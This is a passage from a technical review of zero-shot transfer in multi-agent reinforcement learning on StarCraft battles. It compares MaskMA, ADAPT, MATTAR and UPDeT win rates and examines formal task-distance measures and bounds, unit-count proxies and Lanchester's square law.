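In *MaskMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested these ideas on a much wider range of battles. They trained expert policies on 11 SMAC maps with a reinforcement learning method called ACE, then recorded 10,000 games on most maps and 50,000 on 3s_vs_5z and MMM2. MaskMA learns by imitation, predicting the experts' actions at each step.

Its input has one vector of 42 numbers for each unit at each of the last ten steps, so a battle with 17 units gives 170 vectors. Each vector has the same layout on every map:

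- one number for the unit's side
- ten for its type
- two for its position
- one for health and two for shields
- one for the time until it can fire again
- seven for its last action
- eighteen for the terrain around it

MaskMA scores an attack by unit i on unit j as FC(hᵢ ⊕ hⱼ), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the output vectors for the two units, ⊕ joins them, and FC is a small layer shared by every pair. It scores healing the same way, with a teammate as the target. A separate layer uses hᵢ alone to score movement and other actions that have no target.

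MaskMA is named for its masking of units, which is separate from the masking of impossible actions. During training the network can use information about every unit on the map, but in a decentralised test each agent can use only information about the units within its sight. Liu and colleagues therefore hide a random share of the units at each training step, from none to all, so that the policy learns to act on incomplete information.

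Each of four trained policies played 32 games per map. In decentralised tests, MaskMA won 89 per cent of games on its training maps and 78 per cent on 60 new ones. MADT, an earlier transformer that pads its action list, won 52 per cent and 44 per cent. The two did about equally well on the training map 8m_vs_9m, but on the new map 10m_vs_11m MaskMA won 79 per cent of games and MADT won none.

Having more units did not by itself lower MaskMA's win rate. On new maps, it won 74 per cent of games with up to ten units in total, 80 per cent with ten to twenty, and 79 per cent with more than twenty.

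The next table shows what each part of the design contributed, as average win rates on the 11 training maps.

| Design | Agents use all units in tests | Agents use only visible units |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer with a padded action list | 44.7 | 8.0 |
| With random masking | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| With target-based scores | 91.3 | 41.6 |
| With both | 90.9 | 89.4 |

Target-based scores account for most of the gain when agents can see all the units, and random masking lets the policy cope with limited sight. Hiding a random share of units gave a decentralised win rate of 89 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for hiding a fixed 80 per cent of units and 58 per cent for hiding a fixed 20 per cent. These results come from the training maps, so they show that the design helps one network learn 11 different battles, but not how much each part adds to transfer.

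Two features of the test probably inflate MaskMA's win rate. Its agents know how soon a visible teammate can fire again, which SMAC's standard observation leaves out. Many of the new maps also favour the allied team, for example by pitting five marines against four, or a colossus and four zealots against two stalkers and three zealots. MaskMA won at least 95 per cent of games on 27 of the 60 new maps and less than 30 per cent on eight. Its average win rate of 78 per cent therefore depends heavily on which maps Liu and colleagues chose.

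### ADAPT: training without shared information

UPDeT and MaskMA both use information during training that no single agent would have. In *ADAPT* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead trains its own network from its own observations and the shared reward, without seeing the full state or the other agents' observations.

The network resembles UPDeT's, with one vector per unit. A recurrent layer keeps a separate memory of each unit, and attention then combines information across units. The average of the outputs gives the values of movement and other untargeted actions, while each enemy's own output gives the value of attacking it. An extra training loss penalises any mismatch between how much the observation changed between two steps and how much the memory and attention outputs changed.

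Separate training creates a new compatibility problem. Training on 3m produces three different networks, but 5m has five marines, and it isn't obvious which network should control which marine. One solution is voting: all three networks propose an action for each marine, and the majority wins. Zhang and colleagues developed an alternative called FINE, which at every step follows the network with the highest value of:

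F = max Qₜ / max Q₀

Qₜ is the network's estimate of future reward at step t, and Q₀ is its estimate at the start of the episode. If one network's estimate has fallen from 20 to 15 and another's from 10 to 8, FINE follows the second because its Qₜ/Q₀ is higher (0.80 against 0.75), even though its estimate is lower. Dividing by Q₀ keeps a network that overestimates everything from always being chosen. However, the estimates were learned in the old battle and may be wrong in the new one.

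Zhang and colleagues compared ADAPT with UPDeT and OPT, another transformer-based method for varying numbers of units. They took UPDeT's scores from its original paper.

| Method | 3m, after training | 5m, zero-shot | 5m, after training | 7m, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT with FINE | 98.8 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 85.8 |
| ADAPT with voting | 98.8 | 43.1 | 98.1 | 73.4 |
| UPDeT | Not reported | 39.0 | 98.0 | 63.0 |
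| OPT | 99.1 | 15.1 | 98.8 | 80.1 |
| OPT, decentralised training | 99.3 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 20.2 |

Every method in the table can play the new battles, and the reported training scores are all above 94 per cent, yet zero-shot win rates range from 13 to 86 per cent. Policies trained on 5m win almost every game there, so the low zero-shot scores on 5m are not due to its difficulty. ADAPT's lead over UPDeT on 7m is harder to interpret because UPDeT had already trained on both 3m and 5m. FINE's advantage over voting on 5m is about the size of the variation between training runs, but in a simpler predator–prey game FINE beat voting in 9 of 12 new set-ups.

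In a variant called ADAPT-share, each agent computes an update from its own observations and shares it with the others. All the agents apply the combined update, so they end up with identical networks and there is no need to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues report transfer results for ADAPT-share only in the predator–prey game.

### Interchangeable units, and slots for their types

Designs with one vector per unit treat units as interchangeable apart from their features. If two enemies have the same type, health, position and history, the network gives them the same score. This suits StarCraft, where one healthy marine fights like another, and makes it harder for the network to memorise rules such as "agent 4 attacks enemy 2". The network can still memorise such rules on a map with fixed starting positions, because it can recognise a unit by where it stands.

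The designs also depend on the vector having a place for every feature that matters, including the unit's type. MaskMA uses ten slots for the type, one for each of the nine SMAC unit types and one spare. The slot for the unit's own type is set to 1 and the others to 0.

Suppose researchers left every map with a colossus out of training. The input slot that marks a unit as a colossus would then be 0 in every training example. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the training examples would never change the weights for this slot. Those weights would keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. When a colossus appears in a test, the policy still runs without an error and can use the unit's position and health, but the type slot adds either noise or almost nothing because the policy hasn't learned what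 a colossus does.

Putting the colossus in the stalker slot would remove the noise, but the policy would wrongly treat it as a stalker. Describing units in text instead of slots avoids untrained slots, though a policy must still learn what the words imply in battle.

MaskMA's results do not test this case, because all nine types appear in its training maps. The closest example is the hydralisk, which appears only as an ally in training. MaskMA won 98 per cent of games on 8z_vs_6h, where hydralisks are the enemy. Its training had covered hydralisks and enemies separately, but it also had the stronger army in that battle. The usual offline test sets don't test untrained slots either. In the three sets that *STAIRS-Former* uses, the training and test battles share the same unit types and differ only in how many of each there are.

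### Compatible policies that lose

Even a policy with no untrained slots can fail in an easy battle. After training on 3s5z, MaskMA won 99 per cent of games on that map but only 9 per cent on 2s3z, which has fewer of the same two unit types. The 2s3z result was similar across all four training runs. Attacking the nearest enemy wins 90 per cent of games on 2s3z, and Zhang and colleagues reached 97 per cent by training ADAPT on it directly. MaskMA also won only 7 per cent on 2s5z and 12 per cent on 3s2z_vs_2s3z. The eight maps where it did worst all have zealots on the allied team.

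MaskMA lost every game in 7m_vs_9m. When Liu and colleagues added an eighth marine a fifth of the way through the episode, it won 80 per cent of games, close to its 87 per cent on the training map 8m_vs_9m. When they started with 8m_vs_9m and disabled one marine at the same point, its win rate fell to 2 per cent. The network could run in all of these battles, but having one marine fewer meant that it almost always lost instead of usually winning. Liu and colleagues did not train a separate policy on 7m_vs_9m for comparison, so MaskMA may have lost there because the battle is unfamiliar or because seven marines can hardly ever beat nine.

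## Formal measures of the distance between two tasks

A measure of the distance between two battles would let researchers estimate how well a policy will transfer before they test it. The distance should be larger where policies transfer less well. Three kinds of distance could apply to StarCraft. One compares the effects of the same actions in the same situation, another compares the make-up of the two teams, and the simplest compares only the unit counts.

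### Comparing the tasks or comparing the results

*A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides measures of task similarity into two families. Model-based measures, which include the three StarCraft distances, compare the tasks' states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Performance-based measures compare what agents learn, for example by checking how much a policy from one task helps in the other.

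The zero-shot win rate is itself a performance-based measure. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) uses zero-shot transfer this way for classification tasks. It trains a network on task A, then divides the network's error on task B by its error on B with shuffled labels. A StarCraft version could divide a policy's win rate on a held-out battle by that of a specialist trained on the same battle. This ratio would describe transfer well, but researchers could calculate it only after running the test. Visús and colleagues consider the measured gain from transfer the best way to judge similarity, but useless for choosing which task to transfer from. Researchers can calculate model-based measures in advance, but Visús and colleagues know of no guarantee that the most similar task is similar enough to help.

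Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025), agents learning different tasks shared their policies. They used each other's policies unequally, even though the similarity between tasks was symmetric. Policies from easier tasks helped agents learn harder tasks that they could not learn alone. The three StarCraft distances are also symmetric, so they cannot represent this difference between directions.

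Visús and colleagues doubt that any one measure suits every problem. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two families and still says a comprehensive measure is difficult to find.

### The transition–reward distance

Hidaoui and colleagues define the distance between tasks z and z′ as the largest value, over all states s and joint actions a, of:

|R_z(s, a) − R_z′(s, a)| + γR_max / (1 − γ) × D_TV(P_z, P_z′)

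The first term is the difference in immediate reward. D_TV is the total variation distance between the two tasks' transition probabilities, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two tasks have no possible next state in common. R_max is the largest reward available in one step, so R_max / (1 − γ) is the highest possible discounted return. Multiplying D_TV by this return converts the difference in transition probabilities into the amount of future reward that might depend on it.

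Suppose γ is 0.99 and R_max is 1. In some situation, an attack earns 0.2 points in one task and 0.3 in the other, and the total variation distance is 0.01. The value for that situation is 0.1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.09. The distance between the tasks is the largest such value, so a single unusual situation can determine it.

### The coverage theorem

Hidaoui and colleagues use this distance to limit a policy's regret on a held-out task, which is how much less return it earns than the best policy for that task. Their theorem is:

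regret ≤ ε_train + 2L × distance to the nearest training task

It rests on three assumptions:

- All tasks have the same states and actions, which padding and masking can arrange, and the same probabilities for the starting state.
- For any policy, the expected returns in two tasks differ by at most L times the distance between them. This is the smoothness assumption.
- On every training task, the trained policy earns within ε_train of the best possible return.

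The proof compares the best policy for the held-out task with the trained policy by way of the nearest training task, at distance r.

1. Move the held-out task's best policy to the training task. By smoothness, its return falls by at most Lr.
2. Replace it with the trained policy. The first policy cannot beat the best policy for the training task, and the trained policy is within ε_train of that, so this step loses at most ε_train.
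3. Move the trained policy to the held-out task. By smoothness, its return again falls by at most Lr.

For example, suppose the best possible return on the held-out task is 18, Lr is 2 and ε_train is 1. The best policy for the held-out task earns at least 16 on the training task, so the trained policy earns at least 15 there. The trained policy then earns at least 13 on the held-out task, so its regret is at most 5.

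The theorem separates two reasons for failure, a high ε_train and a large distance to the nearest training task. A larger network may lower ε_train but does not change the distance. Adding a training task can shorten the distance, but the network then has more tasks to learn and may play each less well. Because the theorem uses only the nearest training task, the bound for 4m does not account for having training battles on both sides, 3m and 6m.

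### How large the bound is in practice

Hidaoui and colleagues prove that smoothness holds if rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with distance. If the reward difference is at most L_R times the distance, and the total variation distance is at most L_P times the distance, then:

L = L_R / (1 − γ) + γL_P R_max / (1 − γ)²

The paper does not put numbers into this formula, so the calculations here are our own. The definition of the distance gives L_R = 1 and L_P = (1 − γ) / (γR_max), which makes L = 2 / (1 − γ). With the paper's training discount of γ = 0.99, L is 200. A slightly tighter argument that bounds the two differences together would reduce L to 100.

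Suppose that two tasks are identical except that one action in one state has wholly different outcomes. The total variation distance there is 1, so the distance between the tasks is at least 99 R_max. The theorem's bound on regret is then at least ε_train + 2 × 200 × 99 R_max, which equals ε_train + 39,600 R_max. The highest possible return is 100 R_max, so the bound is uninformative, and halving L would not change that. Even with identical rewards, the bound falls below the highest possible return only if the total variation distance is under about 0.0025 for every action in every state.

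StarCraft battles are much further apart than this. Suppose 5m and 5m_vs_6m are padded so that both have a slot for a sixth enemy. That slot is always empty in 5m, so we must define what would happen if it held a live marine. If the software deletes the marine, the outcome never matches that in 5m_vs_6m, and the total variation distance is 1. If the normal rules of the game apply, the two battles can share the same transition probabilities and differ in their starting states, which breaks the assumption of a common start. Hidaoui and colleagues suggest adding the total variation distance between the starting states to the task distance, but this is also 1 because the two battles never start in the same state. By this part of the measure, 5m is as far from 5m_vs_6m as from 27m_vs_30m.

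Total variation doesn't measure how close two different outcomes are. If a marine always ends a step at position 10.0 in one task and 10.1 in the other, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the two positions were on opposite sides of the map.

Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, prove a similar bound for moving the best policy from one task to another. With a discount of 0.99 and the same R_max in both tasks, the bound is again 39,600 R_max when outcomes are wholly different. Both bounds divide by (1 − γ)² because a difference could recur at every step and lose all the remaining reward each time, though this rarely happens in StarCraft battles.

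### Measures that can be estimated from play

Less strict measures give more reasonable numbers. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025), which learns task representations, averages this kind of distance over recorded situations instead of taking the worst one. It also replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one task's outcomes have to move to match the other's. For the marine at 10.0 or 10.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

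Alam and colleagues estimate how similar two tasks are using random play from both. They train one network to predict the next state in the first task and another to predict the reward, then measure the networks' errors on play from the second task. In tests on simulated robots, the measured difference in dynamics rose roughly linearly as they increased the damping in a running robot's joints. It also rose steadily as they changed the length of a four-legged robot's legs.

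These measures lose the theorem's guarantee, because a situation that is rare in the recordings can still decide a battle. Alam and colleagues warn that their method may fail where random play does not capture the dynamics. Random play probably does not capture them in 3s_vs_5z, because stalkers acting at random would rarely kite the zealots, so the recordings would contain little of the play that decides the battle.

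### Comparing team compositions

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, measure the distance between teams. They give each unit a capability vector, a list of numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. Each unit also has an influence weight aᵢ, and the weights of a team add up to 1. The distance between teams x and y is the largest entry, ignoring signs, of:

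Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the capability vectors of unit i in the two teams, respectively. The measure compares the teams' weighted average capabilities and takes the largest difference.

To turn this distance into bounds, Mahajan and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on capabilities. Every bound contains the same factor:

K = (s_max + γmV_mid) / (γ(1 − γ))

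where m is the number of capabilities, s_max reflects how strongly rewards depend on them, and V_mid is half the highest return that the best policy can expect from any state.

| Change | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Swap one unit for another | K × the unit's weight × the largest difference between the two units in any capability |
| Remove a unit | K × its weight × its largest difference from the average of the remaining team |
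| Add a unit | K × its weight × its largest difference from the average of the existing team |
| Use team y's best policy with team x | 2K × the distance between the teams |

The first three rows bound the change in the best possible return, but only the last of the table's rows shows how well the old policy would play with the new team, because it bounds regret. Mahajan and colleagues extend this result to the optimal policy for the nearest training team, whose regret is at most 2K times the distance to that team. Their bound has the same form as the coverage theorem, but without the training error.

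Suppose a Terran team has five units, each weighted 0.2, and the capability vector records only a unit's type, with a 1 for its own type and a 0 for the other two among marine, marauder and medivac. Replacing one marauder with a marine lowers the marauder average by 0.2 and raises the marine average by 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. Replacing the marauder with a medivac also gives 0.2, even though a marine can shoot and a medivac can only heal.

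A different description can separate the two swaps. If the three numbers stand for shooting, toughness and healing, a marauder could be (0.5, 0.5, 0), a marine (0.7, 0.3, 0) and a medivac (0, 0.3, 0.7). The marine swap then gives a distance of 0.04 and the medivac swap 0.14. But we invented these values, and different ones would give different distances. To choose the values well, a researcher would already need to know which abilities matter for transfer.

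The bounds are also very loose when the discount factor is close to 1. With three unit types and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound for swapping one unit in a team of five is at least 30 times the optimal policy's highest expected return from any state. The bound for swapping one unit could fall below that return only in teams of more than 150 units, while the largest allied team in SMAC has 27.

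The measure also doesn't distinguish between all-marine teams of different sizes. A new marine matches the team's existing average exactly, so the bound for adding it is zero. Under the linear assumption, every policy would do equally well with seven marines or eight, but MaskMA lost every game on 7m_vs_9m and won most on 8m_vs_9m. The measure also leaves out the enemy team, so the distance between 10m_vs_11m and 10m_vs_12m is zero.

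The linear assumption makes an extra marine redundant. The linear model draws the next state as if one unit, chosen at random according to the weights, had determined it. In StarCraft, however, all units act at once, so eight marines deal more damage per step than seven. Units can also make each other more useful, as when a medivac heals the marine holding the front line.

Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive. They also consider rewards that depend on products of up to k capabilities, which could arise if healing helped only a team that could also shoot. Their upper limit on the effect of a small change in one unit then grows roughly as k × 2ᵏ. By their formula, the limit is 5 times as large for k = 2 as for k = 1, and 129 times as large for k = 5. The actual effect may be smaller, but the limit allows for cases where only the right combination of units succeeds.

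They tested several of the bounds in a simple game in which agents collect fruit on an eight-by-eight grid. Each agent's capabilities are the values it gets from different kinds of fruit, which suits the linear assumption. The measured differences stayed within the bounds, and the bound on transfer was fairly tight. Their StarCraft experiments measured how well agents handled new teams and did not test the bounds.

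### Proxy coverage from unit counts

Hidaoui and colleagues could not calculate the transition–reward distance for their tasks, so they used a simpler substitute. They describe each marine battle by two numbers, its allies and its enemies, and scale each number to run from 0 to 1 across all the training and test battles. The proxy coverage of a held-out battle is:

1 − straight-line distance to the nearest training battle

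The training battles are 3m, 5m_vs_6m, 6m, 7m_vs_8m and 10m. Across all the battles, allies range from 3 to 13 and enemies from 3 to 15. Dividing each count by its range means that one extra ally moves a battle by 1/10 and one extra enemy by 1/12. The table gives the distances we calculated for the seven held-out battles.

| Held-out battle | Nearest training battle | Distance | Proxy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
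| 5m | 5m_vs_6m | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10m | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 9m_vs_10m | 10m | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4m | 3m | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 7m_vs_8m | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 10m_vs_12m | 10m | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 13m_vs_15m | 10m | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The measure clearly identifies 13m_vs_15m as the least covered battle, but it is less informative about the balance of forces. The nearest training battle to 10m_vs_11m is 10m, an even fight, although 7m_vs_8m also has one more enemy than allies. An extra ally adds slightly more distance than an extra enemy, so 11m_vs_10m would be further from 10m than 10m_vs_11m is, even though the former should be easier to win.

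The scaling also depends on which battles are in the test set. Adding 27m_vs_30m would raise the coverage of 4m from 0.87 to 0.94, and that of 13m_vs_15m from 0.49 to 0.78, without any change to the training. Because the descriptor leaves out unit types, it would also put 5m and 2s3z at distance zero. This doesn't affect Hidaoui and colleagues' experiments, which use only marines.

They found that proxy coverage rose in all four environments as they added training tasks, and they present this as consistent with the theorem. But proxy coverage cannot fall when a task is added, because the nearest training task either stays the same or is replaced by a closer one. Testing whether proxy coverage predicts transfer would require comparing it with results on individual battles.

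The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to a distance based on unit counts. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that smoothness may fail when the structure of tasks changes abruptly, and adding or removing one marine can be such a change. Suppose each added or removed unit counts as a distance of 1, and the undiscounted return is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. MaskMA's return was then 0.87 on 8m_vs_9m and 0 on 7m_vs_9m, which has one fewer allied marine. Smoothness has to hold for every policy, so L must be at least 0.87. For a task one unit away from training, the theorem then limits regret to 1.74 plus the training error, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The transition–reward distance avoids this failure of smoothness only because abrupt changes make the distance itself very large.

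### Same units in a different engine

SMAClite, the imitation of SMAC that runs without the StarCraft II engine, is a hard case for all three measures. Michalski and colleagues copied SMAC's battles, unit attributes and enemy behaviour. They found that changing the difficulty of the built-in AI, or removing it, made no difference in three SMAC battles, because the enemy units follow an order in the map file to advance and attack.

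Unit counts and team compositions are therefore identical in the two versions of each battle, which gives a distance of zero and a proxy coverage of 1. The transition–reward distance is probably near its maximum, because the engines move units differently and the next states often won't match exactly. Michalski and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. They trained one policy per battle in SMAClite, using a different algorithm each time, and ran it in SMAC without further training. The table shows average returns, and we calculated the last column ourselves.

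| Battle | SMAClite, end of training | SMAC, start of training | SMAC, end of training | Share of return kept in SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bane_vs_bane | 19.14 | 18.97 | 19.84 | 104% |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 16.22 | 0 | 11.4 | 70% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 18.1 | 3.13 | 9.33 | 52% |
| 3s5z | 20 | 3.09 | 8.96 | 45% |
| MMM2 | 24.63 | 1.87 | 6.70 | 27% |
| corridor | 20.25 | 3.35 | 4.48 | 22% |

In 2s_vs_1sc, where two stalkers face a spine crawler (a defensive structure), the policy's return rose from 0 to 11.4, so it learned behaviour useful for SMAC. Its apparent success on bane_vs_bane is much weaker evidence of such learning, because an almost untrained policy already earned 18.97 there.

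These returns also put an upper limit on the win rates. In SMAC, a win is worth about 20 points and a loss at least 0, so the corridor policy can have won at most about 22 per cent of its SMAC games, and the MMM2 policy at most about 34 per cent.

Michalski and colleagues describe engine differences that help explain the losses. In corridor, the zealots learned to form a line that SMAClite's zerglings struggled to get around, but StarCraft II's zerglings were much better at surrounding it. Attacks also take effect instantly in SMAClite, whereas StarCraft II plays an attack animation first, which gives units time to get away. Kiting is therefore harder in SMAClite, and policies trained there learned it under different timing.

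The drop on MMM2 probably has more to do with rewards. SMAC deducts points when enemies heal, but SMAClite does not. In SMAClite, the allied team learned to raise its return above 20 by leaving the enemy medivac until last and repeatedly damaging the units it healed. In SMAC, the deduction for healing cancels the gain from repeated damage. A measure based on unit types and counts would not capture this difference.

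The table cannot establish which battles transfer best, because it has only one policy per battle and each uses a different algorithm. But it shows that policies can lose most of their return even when the two armies are identical.

### Why the distances do not yet predict win rates

The coverage theorem explains why training on a nearby task can help, but it only limits how bad the result can be, so a policy may still transfer perfectly to a task that is far away by this measure. For example, if SMAC multiplied all the rewards in one battle by ten, the distance from the original battle would be large, but the best policy would be the same and would win just as often.

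The theorem also concerns regret, which can be low even when the win rate is low. If no policy can win 7m_vs_9m and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, a policy that loses every game has no regret. Predicting a win rate therefore requires estimating the battle's difficulty as well as its distance from the training tasks.

Distances without a guarantee could still be useful if they correlated with transfer. Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues (2022) tested this in simple mazes in *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. In each of eight conditions, they generated a target maze and 100 source mazes, trained an agent in each source maze, and used what it had learned as the starting point for training in the target. To calculate the distance between two mazes, they compared them state by state, using the rewards and where each action led, then combined the results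 into a single number.

A good measure would have shown a strong negative correlation between distance and performance. For the two structural measures Ashcraft and colleagues tried, the correlations across all conditions were between −0.08 and 0.20. Some conditions had the expected negative correlation, but no measure had it consistently. They suggest that reward size was one cause of the weak results, because under one measure a larger reward for reaching the goal increased the distance without necessarily affecting transfer. Their agents kept learning in the target maze, so the experiment did not test zero-shot transfer.

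The state-by-state comparisons were more useful than the single distance. Ashcraft and colleagues used them to decide which learned values to copy from one maze to the other. With their best method, agents averaged 84 to 87 per cent of optimal performance early in training, depending on the condition, compared with 14 to 46 per cent for the best version of an earlier method. They concluded that reducing the state comparisons to one number discarded useful information.

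## Changing the number of units: unfamiliar tasks and hard tasks

Battles are easiest to compare by their unit counts, and several papers report enough separate win rates to test whether battles with similar counts are close to each other. The simplest test uses battles between equal teams of marines that differ only in team size.

Wang and colleagues trained policies on expert recordings of a single battle, either 3m or 10m, and tested them on marine battles of other sizes. Their method, SD-CQL, learns reusable patterns of behaviour, while BC-t only imitates the recorded actions. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

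| Trained on | Tested on | SD-CQL | BC-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 3m | 5m | 91 | 82 |
| 3m | 8m | 45 | 39 |
| 3m | 10m | 37 | 21 |
| 3m | 12m | 31 | 9 |
| 10m | 10m | 99 | 100 |
| 10m | 8m | 100 | 99 |
| 10m | 5m | 93 | 4 |
| 10m | 4m | 64 | 1 |
| 10m | 3m | 41 | 0 |

Win rates fall as team sizes move further from those in training, even though the battles are easy. QMIX policies trained directly on 3m, 5m or 10m win 99 per cent of games. So when the training set has only one battle and the two teams stay equal in size, a new battle is closer to the training battle if it has a similar number of units.

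For SD-CQL, the proportional change in team size predicts the win rate better than the difference does. Going from 10m to 5m and from 3m to 8m both change each team by five marines, but SD-CQL wins 93 per cent after the first change, which halves the team, and 45 per cent after the second, which multiplies it by 2.7. BC-t doesn't follow this pattern, winning 82 per cent when it goes from 3m to 5m but 4 per cent from 10m to 5m. How close two tasks are therefore depends partly on how the policy learns. The results also vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points for SD-CQL's win rate on 10m after training on 3m.

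### How MATTAR represents a new battle

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling*, trained on several battles at once and included outnumbered teams. Their method, MATTAR, describes each battle with a vector of 32 numbers, which the policy receives as an extra input. It works in four steps:

1. Give each training battle a random vector, adjust the vectors so that they are all at right angles to each other, and then keep them fixed.
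2. Train a network called the representation explainer, which turns a battle's vector into the weights of a forward model. The forward model predicts the next state, the next observations and the reward from the current situation and the agents' actions.
3. Train one policy on all the training battles. Its network handles different team sizes in much the same way as UPDeT's.
4. For a new battle, keep the policy and the explainer fixed, and find the vector that gives the best predictions there.

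Qin and colleagues keep the training vectors fixed because learning them together with the explainer worked badly. The network could learn to make no use of the vectors, which sometimes shrank to nearly zero.

The vector for a new battle is a mixture of the training vectors:

z = μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂ + … + μₙzₙ

The weights μ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the best weights are 0.6 for one training battle and 0.4 for another, the policy's input lies 40 per cent of the way from the first battle's vector to the second's.

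MATTAR fits these weights on 50,000 steps of play in the new battle, or roughly 2,500 games in 3m, where a game lasts about 20 steps. Training a policy takes about two million steps. MATTAR is not strictly zero-shot, because it uses observations and rewards from the new battle. But the policy network doesn't change, so it can win only with behaviour that it learned in other battles.

### Nearby battles that the policy loses

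For the marine tests, Qin and colleagues trained MATTAR on 5m, 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m and 10m_vs_11m. They compared it with UPDeT, which learns from one battle at a time. They tested the UPDeT policy from each training battle and reported the best and average win rates. The table gives the straight-line distance from each test battle to the nearest training battle, where a difference of one ally or one enemy counts as a distance of 1.

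| Held-out battle | Distance | MATTAR | UPDeT, best source | UPDeT, average source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 2.8 | 94 | 42 | 17 |
| 7m | 2.2 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 4m | 1.4 | 99 | 97 | 57 |
| 6m_vs_7m | 1.4 | 76 | 82 | 33 |
| 7m_vs_8m | 1.4 | 83 | 70 | 36 |
| 9m_vs_10m | 1.4 | 84 | 92 | 46 |
| 6m, 8m, 9m and 10m | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 72 to 98 |
| 10m_vs_12m | 1.0 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 4m_vs_5m | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

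The two battles that MATTAR almost always lost are among the closest to training by this measure. 4m_vs_5m is one ally away from 5m. 3m is further away, with two fewer marines on each side than 5m, yet MATTAR won 94 per cent of games on it. (The paper's map list gives 3m five enemy marines, but this must be a misprint because the paper also describes the battle as symmetric.) Across the twelve battles, the correlation between distance and win rate is +0.29, whereas a useful distance would have a strong negative correlation. Even with the counts scaled, as Hidaoui and colleagues do for proxy coverage, 3m is the furthest battle and 10m_vs_12m is among the nearest.

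The UPDeT results on a training battle show how much one extra enemy can matter. On 5m_vs_6m, the best of the four policies won 93 per cent of games and the average across all four was 24 per cent, so the other three won about 1 per cent on average. The best policy was presumably the one trained on that battle. One of the other three had trained on 5m, where the same five allies face one fewer enemy.

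Choosing the best source helps a lot, but it isn't zero-shot because it requires testing every policy on the held-out battle. Even with this advantage, UPDeT won 42 per cent of games on 3m, less than half of MATTAR's win rate, but the best UPDeT policy did better than MATTAR on 6m_vs_7m and 9m_vs_10m.

### Balance of forces and Lanchester's square law

The ratio of enemies to allies explains the marine results better than raw counts do. The ratio is 1.0 in both 3m and 5m, so they are at distance zero from the training tasks, while 4m_vs_5m has a ratio of 1.25, outside the training range of 1.0 to 1.2. But the ratio doesn't explain why MATTAR won 69 per cent of games in 5m_vs_6m and only 8 per cent in 10m_vs_12m, since both have a ratio of 1.2.

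Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the time of the First World War, also takes the size of the battle into account. It assumes that all units are equally good and that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of opponents still firing. With a allies and e enemies alive, e² − a² then stays constant during the fight. When the last ally dies, the number of enemies left is the square root of that constant. In 4m_vs_5m, that is √(25 − 16) = 3.

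The next table applies both measures to every outnumbered marine battle in the experiment.

| Battle | Training battle? | Enemies per ally | Enemies left by the square law | MATTAR win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | Yes | 1.10 | 4.6 | 81 |
| 9m_vs_10m | No | 1.11 | 4.4 | 84 |
| 8m_vs_9m | Yes | 1.13 | 4.1 | 96 |
| 7m_vs_8m | No | 1.14 | 3.9 | 83 |
| 6m_vs_7m | No | 1.17 | 3.6 | 76 |
| 5m_vs_6m | Yes | 1.20 | 3.3 | 69 |
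| 10m_vs_12m | No | 1.20 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 4m_vs_5m | No | 1.25 | 3.0 | 2 |

The square law correctly marks 10m_vs_12m as unusual, because it predicts 6.6 surviving enemies, well above the training maximum of 4.6. But it makes 4m_vs_5m look familiar, and even slightly easier than 5m_vs_6m. The number of surviving enemies therefore fails on 4m_vs_5m, while the ratio fails on 10m_vs_12m, the other lost battle.

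Under the same law, the teams are evenly matched if each allied marine is (e/a)² times as effective as an enemy marine, which is 1.56 times in 4m_vs_5m and 1.44 times in both 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_12m. Squaring the ratio doesn't change the order of the battles, so the squared ratio has the same problem with 10m_vs_12m as the ratio itself. The law also assumes that every unit can always fire, which is less realistic for large teams, where marines at the back may be out of range.

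Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other groups of units. They trained one policy on 2s3z, 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and another on MMM, MMM2 and MMM4, which mix marines, marauders and medivacs.

| Held-out battle | Allies against enemies | Enemies per ally | MATTAR | UPDeT, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s4z | 7 against 7 | 1.00 | 99 | 98 |
| 4s7z | 11 against 11 | 1.00 | 73 | 29 |
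| 4s7z_vs_4s8z | 11 against 12 | 1.09 | 14 | 0 |
| 2s3z_vs_2s4z | 5 against 6 | 1.20 | 2 | 0 |
| MMM0 | 8 against 8 | 1.00 | 100 | 43 |
| MMM1 | 9 against 10 | 1.11 | 99 | 77 |
| MMM3 | 11 against 13 | 1.18 | 86 | 70 |
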